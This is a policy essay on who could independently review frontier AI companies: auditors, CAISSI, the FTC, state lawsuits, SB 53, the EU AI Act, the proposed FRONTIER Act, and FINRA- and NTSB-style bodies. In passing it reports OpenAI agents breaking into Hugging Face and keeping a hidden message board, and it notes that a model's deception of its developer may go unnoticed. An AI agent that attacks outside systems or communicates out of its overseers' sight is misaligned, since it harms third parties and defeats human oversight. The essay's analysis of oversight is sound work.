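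Edwards and Chiodo also fear that evaluators who have desks at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise the friends they make there. Yet Chiodo says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Keeping evaluators out of the office would protect their impartiality but deprive them of much of their evidence. It would be better to let them in and have a second team, with no ties to the staff, repeat part of their work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

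An auditor that refuses the company's money still depends on its goodwill, as METR's admission about its Hugging Face report showed. Brundage and colleagues see the same pressure on all evaluators, since they need companies' cooperation to examine future models. Only a right of access that the company can't withdraw would remove that pressure.

### Do the evaluators think too much alike?

Curi reports that some critics have criticized evaluators at METR and elsewhere for close ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and has long taken catastrophic risks from AI seriously. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials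 say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well placed to evaluate those companies' models.

The criticism is that friends at a company might make an evaluator too lenient, while a belief that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe might make the same evaluator too alarmed. METR's mixed reviews of Anthropic's risk reports don't clearly fit either suspicion. The two biases wouldn't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and still trust one company too much.

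The Gujarat reforms wouldn't help much with a shared outlook, because assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool weakens the link between a verdict and the next fee but doesn't change what an auditor believes. Hiring people from outside the AI safety community would bring in other views. The defence contractor Booz Allen, for example, already evaluates AI for clients, and its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complains that many existing evaluations neglect problems such as how often a model writes insecure software. But Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it would have a financial reason to please whoever was paying.

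## Government and industry bodies as reviewers

METR, Apollo Research and Booz Allen can examine a company's models only if the company lets them in. A government can take that choice away, as Ontario did for disputes over life support. But in the United States, the official bodies that exist in December 2026 mostly lack either the power to demand evidence or a staff that specialises in AI, and reviewers with both have only been proposed.

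| In force | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it can compel | Do its findings bind? | Company's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, the federal centre that tests AI models | Commerce Department | Taxpayers | Nothing | No | No set route |
| Federal Trade Commission | The President, with the Senate's consent | Taxpayers | Documents and written answers | Yes, once it issues an order or wins a case | Federal courts |
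| California's attorney general | Voters | Taxpayers | Documents and testimony | Only if a court agrees | State courts |
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | The EU budget | Documents and access to models | Yes, including fines | EU courts |
| State courts | Voters or state officials | Taxpayers | Documents and sworn testimony | Yes | Higher courts |

Someone with a complaint can ask any of the agencies to act but usually can't force them to. Only a court has to answer everyone who files a proper claim.

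### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Trump called it "almost a constitution" (KQED, *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, 2026), but it is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

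The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December each company should have hired an external auditor, formed an internal safety monitoring team and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

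A company could therefore meet its first deadline by signing a contract on December 31 with the most lenient auditor it can find. Under these deadlines, the auditor could also start a month before the standards it should check are in place. If it helps write them during that month, it will later be judging its own work.

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly promised an audit and never meant to get one might face an FTC case. But Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force. He would have to decide whether to pursue companies for breaking an agreement that his own task force manages.

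### CAISSI and the White House

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) assesses the safety of new AI models for the Commerce Department. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit of an AI company costs $1 million or more, so CAISSI's annual budget would pay for at most ten such audits.

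In April the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has run both since. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information, citing a White House official, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The two accounts are more believable together because they are consistent and rely on different kinds of sources, but neither shows that anyone has changed a test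 result.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President might bring the centre more influence and money, and both groups could be right. The end of publication is a bigger problem for outsiders than the new reporting line, because other researchers could repeat published tests and expose a distorted result. If CAISSI announced that a model was safe but kept its evidence private, outsiders could not tell whether the finding was technical or political.

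### The FTC and eight states examine chatbots

The FTC can demand information from companies without first accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions for children and teenagers. Such an inquiry can reveal evidence that a company might not volunteer, but it doesn't end in a ruling on any company's product.

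On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own states' courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists the states as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders. No court has tried the states' main allegations.

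| Untested allegation | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that users would trust it and spend more time with it | Design documents and internal experiments |
| ChatGPT reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice | How often this happens across many conversations, not only the worst ones |
| It has encouraged people to harm themselves or others, and helped them plan attacks | The conversations themselves, and evidence about other causes |
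| OpenAI misled consumers and failed to disclose known risks | What staff knew, and when, compared with what the company told the public |

Courts are well suited to disputes in which a judge or jury must compare a company's public statement with what it knew, because each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports a lawsuit that also includes an accusation about hacking. OpenAI has already admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face, so if the states rely on that attack, the argument will be mostly about legal responsibility.

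A court is much less suited to judging one of the demands. Some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Researchers have no agreed test for this. A judge would have to invent one or choose between experts, so the order would depend on a standard that nobody had set beforehand, as with the Alabama hospital's consent forms.

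Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and all eight hold elected office, so they have political reasons to attack an unpopular company. Those reasons would matter more if the attorneys general were also the judges. A ruling can be fair even if the accuser is biased, provided someone else decides and the accused can respond.

The states' suits against OpenAI may never produce a ruling. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that they came after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. A settlement can compensate people and change a product, but a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so outsiders learn much less from a settlement than from a judgment that explains its reasons.

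### State and European law on disputed claims

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating the claims themselves. It forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit.

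New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an AI office within the state's financial regulator.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Unlike METR, the Commission has a legal right of access, which a company can't end by choosing another evaluator.

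A voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, explains how companies can comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with two main exceptions. They can skip the evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is a loophole while evaluators are so scarce. The company also picks the evaluator, so the code leaves the commercial conflict of interest in place.

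Employees have some protection under these laws. If an employee works on the risk of serious incidents, SB 53 bars the company from punishing them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In Europe, staff can write to the Commission's AI Office through a confidential channel, and EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

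California's SB 53 currently protects mainly what employees tell their employer or the state, and its list of protected recipients doesn't include outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which is an outside evaluator and not a protected recipient like the attorney general. As more evaluators move into company offices, employees will increasingly need to know whether the law protects them when they answer an evaluator honestly.

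### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, the most ambitious American proposal, would make outside review compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other members of the House on 23 July 2026, and it was referred to two committees that day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September no AI bill had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

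The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up two kinds of review. A "large" developer, which has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models that only the company's own staff use.

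If an annual audit were the only check, companies would benefit from writing vague frameworks, so the bill requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

Several of its rules would have changed the reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic:

- The verifier must send each report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company can't hold back an unwelcome report or be the only reader of the final version.
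- The verifier must describe any important limit on what it could examine. OpenAI's exclusion of its own safeguards from METR's investigation would have needed an explanation.
- The company may redact trade secrets and some other material, but must describe and justify each cut. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have joined the scheme, can ask the Under Secretary to review a cut that seems too broad.
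- The Under Secretary can order a further assessment to check an earlier finding, much as the engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat.

The main weakness is that the company pays its verifier, which it also picks from the licensed list. Auditors can't accept a fee that depends on their findings, but the section on verifiers has no matching ban and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. Licensing gives some protection because a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out not to be safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company ignored. This gives the verifier a reason to report faults, but only if failures come to light, and catastrophes are rare. Injured people could rarely sue, since the verifier would be immune unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

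Gujarat's original system also relied on certification and the threat of losing it, but auditors still invented readings. Congress could fix this part of the bill by having the Under Secretary assign the verifiers and pay them from a common fund. The bill already makes large developers pay the government a registration fee, so collecting the money would not be hard.

Another problem is that verifiers must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is close to Fuller's example of dividing paintings between museums, because it mixes medicine, jobs, weapons and accidents in one judgment. Two honest verifiers could agree on every fact and reach opposite conclusions. "Catastrophic" also covers only certain kinds of incidents that each cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Disputes over sentience, copied research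 or chatbots that harm teenagers one at a time would mostly fall outside this definition.

Under the bill, companies would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. One type of incident is "loss of control" of a model, which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board on 27 June, but the company says it noticed nothing suspicious about the Hugging Face attack until 19 July. There could have been a dispute about when the 72 hours began.

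Members of the public, presumably including employees, could also report incidents in confidence. The Under Secretary must review companies' reports but only "may" review the public's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes nine sections, none of which includes protection for whistleblowers.

### Emergency orders and the fate of state laws

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

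This gives a company that loses a much better procedure than a Texas family gets. But the summary describes no appeal for someone who thinks the Secretary was wrong not to act. A verifier who finds an imminent danger must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary is free to do nothing. The decision would also be political, because the President can remove the Secretary, and the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and can decide without the Under Secretary's agreement.

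The bill would also stop states from setting their own requirements for transparency, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic AI risk. Trahan's office says the provision is aimed at laws like SB 53 and RAISE. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. One national audit would save scarce evaluators from checking the same company several times.

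However, the federal bill's rule on misleading statements is narrower than California's. California's rule applies to what a developer says about catastrophic risk anywhere, while the federal rule covers only reports that accompany new or substantially changed models, and only statements the developer knows are false. The federal bill does usefully forbid a company to "convey a false impression", which could cover a sentence that is accurate but misleading. OpenAI's support is weaker evidence of the bill's strength than it looks, because the bill would free the company from stricter or conflicting state laws.

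### A self-regulator like the brokers' one

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

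FINRA is a private organisation funded mainly by fees from the firms it oversees. Unlike the companies in Gujarat, where a similar arrangement failed, these firms can't choose their overseer, because almost every broker that deals with the public must belong to FINRA. It can fine a firm or expel it from the business. A firm that loses can appeal to a panel within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, and finally to a court. Customers can make a broker answer a complaint in FINRA's arbitration system. An AI body with the same features would give an injured user a hearing that neither METR's reviews nor the FRONTIER Act offers.

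FINRA's authority depends on law, because Congress made membership compulsory and a federal agency approves its rules. If three AI companies set up a similar body by contract, they could leave when it rejected a model, and a competitor could refuse to join. A body run by the largest companies might also write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The companies haven't announced who would appoint its members, what evidence it could demand or whether a failed test would block a release, so nobody can yet say how independent it would be.

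Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools Bogen lists include measurement standards and a duty to fix the faults testers find. A self-regulator could supply both, but only if it could punish companies that ignored it. Elon Musk has proposed a looser arrangement in which American and Chinese companies test each other's models. This would bring in expertise quickly, but each tester would have a commercial reason to find fault with a rival or to go easy on it in return for the same treatment.

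### An investigator that doesn't assign blame

A standing body could also investigate after something goes wrong. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes. Its investigators can enter the site, take records and demand testimony, and they decide which questions to ask. The board then publishes the probable cause and recommends changes.

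The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) doesn't decide who was at fault, and people suing over a crash can't use its report as evidence, so pilots and engineers have less to fear from answering frankly. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, can punish an airline, and courts can award damages. Because the NTSB is separate from the regulator, it can also criticise the regulator's mistakes.

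An AI investigator with these powers could have asked the questions that OpenAI kept off METR's list, such as who learned of the alarm on 27 June and why testing continued. It could also have spoken to staff without depending on OpenAI to invite it back. The promise not to assign blame would also help, but an employer could still dismiss staff for talking unless the law forbade it.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Airliners carry crash-proof recorders because regulations require them, whereas an AI company decides how long to keep its agents' messages. An investigator would need a rule that forces companies to preserve logs and a working copy of the model. METR couldn't test the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. Unlike a crash, a model's deception of its developer may also go unnoticed.

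The NTSB relies on the companies involved for technical help but keeps them out of the final analysis. A company can petition the board to reconsider if it has new evidence or can show an error. The board's recommendations are not binding. A similar board for AI would therefore be better at establishing what happened than at deciding what the company must do, and a regulator would still have to act on its findings.

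### Political and commercial dependence

A government body needs political support, even though it doesn't rely on the company for contracts. In 2025 President Trump removed both Democratic members of the FTC and a member of the NTSB, agencies designed to operate at a distance from the White House. Governments also have reasons to want good news about AI, including economic growth and competition with China. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, but in a general statement it promised "continued U.S. leadership" in AI.

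Commercial dependence usually makes reviewers lenient, so an outsider can discount a favourable finding and take an adverse one seriously. Political pressure can bias a review in either direction, because an administration may protect a company it sees as a national champion or punish one whose executives have criticised it.

In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, 30% of complaints are true. A friendly reviewer upholds 20% of the true complaints and 5% of the false ones, while a hostile reviewer upholds 90% and 60%.

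| Invented example | Chance the complaint is true if the reviewer upholds it | Chance it is true if the reviewer dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer known to be friendly to the company | 63% | 27% |
| Reviewer known to be hostile | 39% | 10% |
| Equally likely to be either | 42% | 22% |

If outsiders know which way a reviewer leans, they can learn a lot from at least one of its possible rulings. A friendly reviewer's criticism raises the probability from 30% to 63%, and a hostile reviewer's dismissal lowers it to 10%. If they don't know which way the reviewer leans, neither ruling changes the probability nearly as much.

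Political pressure on government reviewers doesn't make company-paid auditors better. A regulator with legal powers can demand a decisive document that a company-paid auditor may never see. But those powers add little credibility if officials can keep the result secret or change it quietly. Courts also face political pressure, especially where voters elect the judges, but they partly make up for it by hearing both sides, giving reasons and letting the loser appeal. CAISSI could start hearing both sides and giving reasons without a new law.

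Governments could also make use of the different biases by having a company-paid verifier and a public agency examine the same evidence separately. If each had to publish its conclusion before seeing the other's, neither a deal with the company nor pressure from the White House would be enough to corrupt both.
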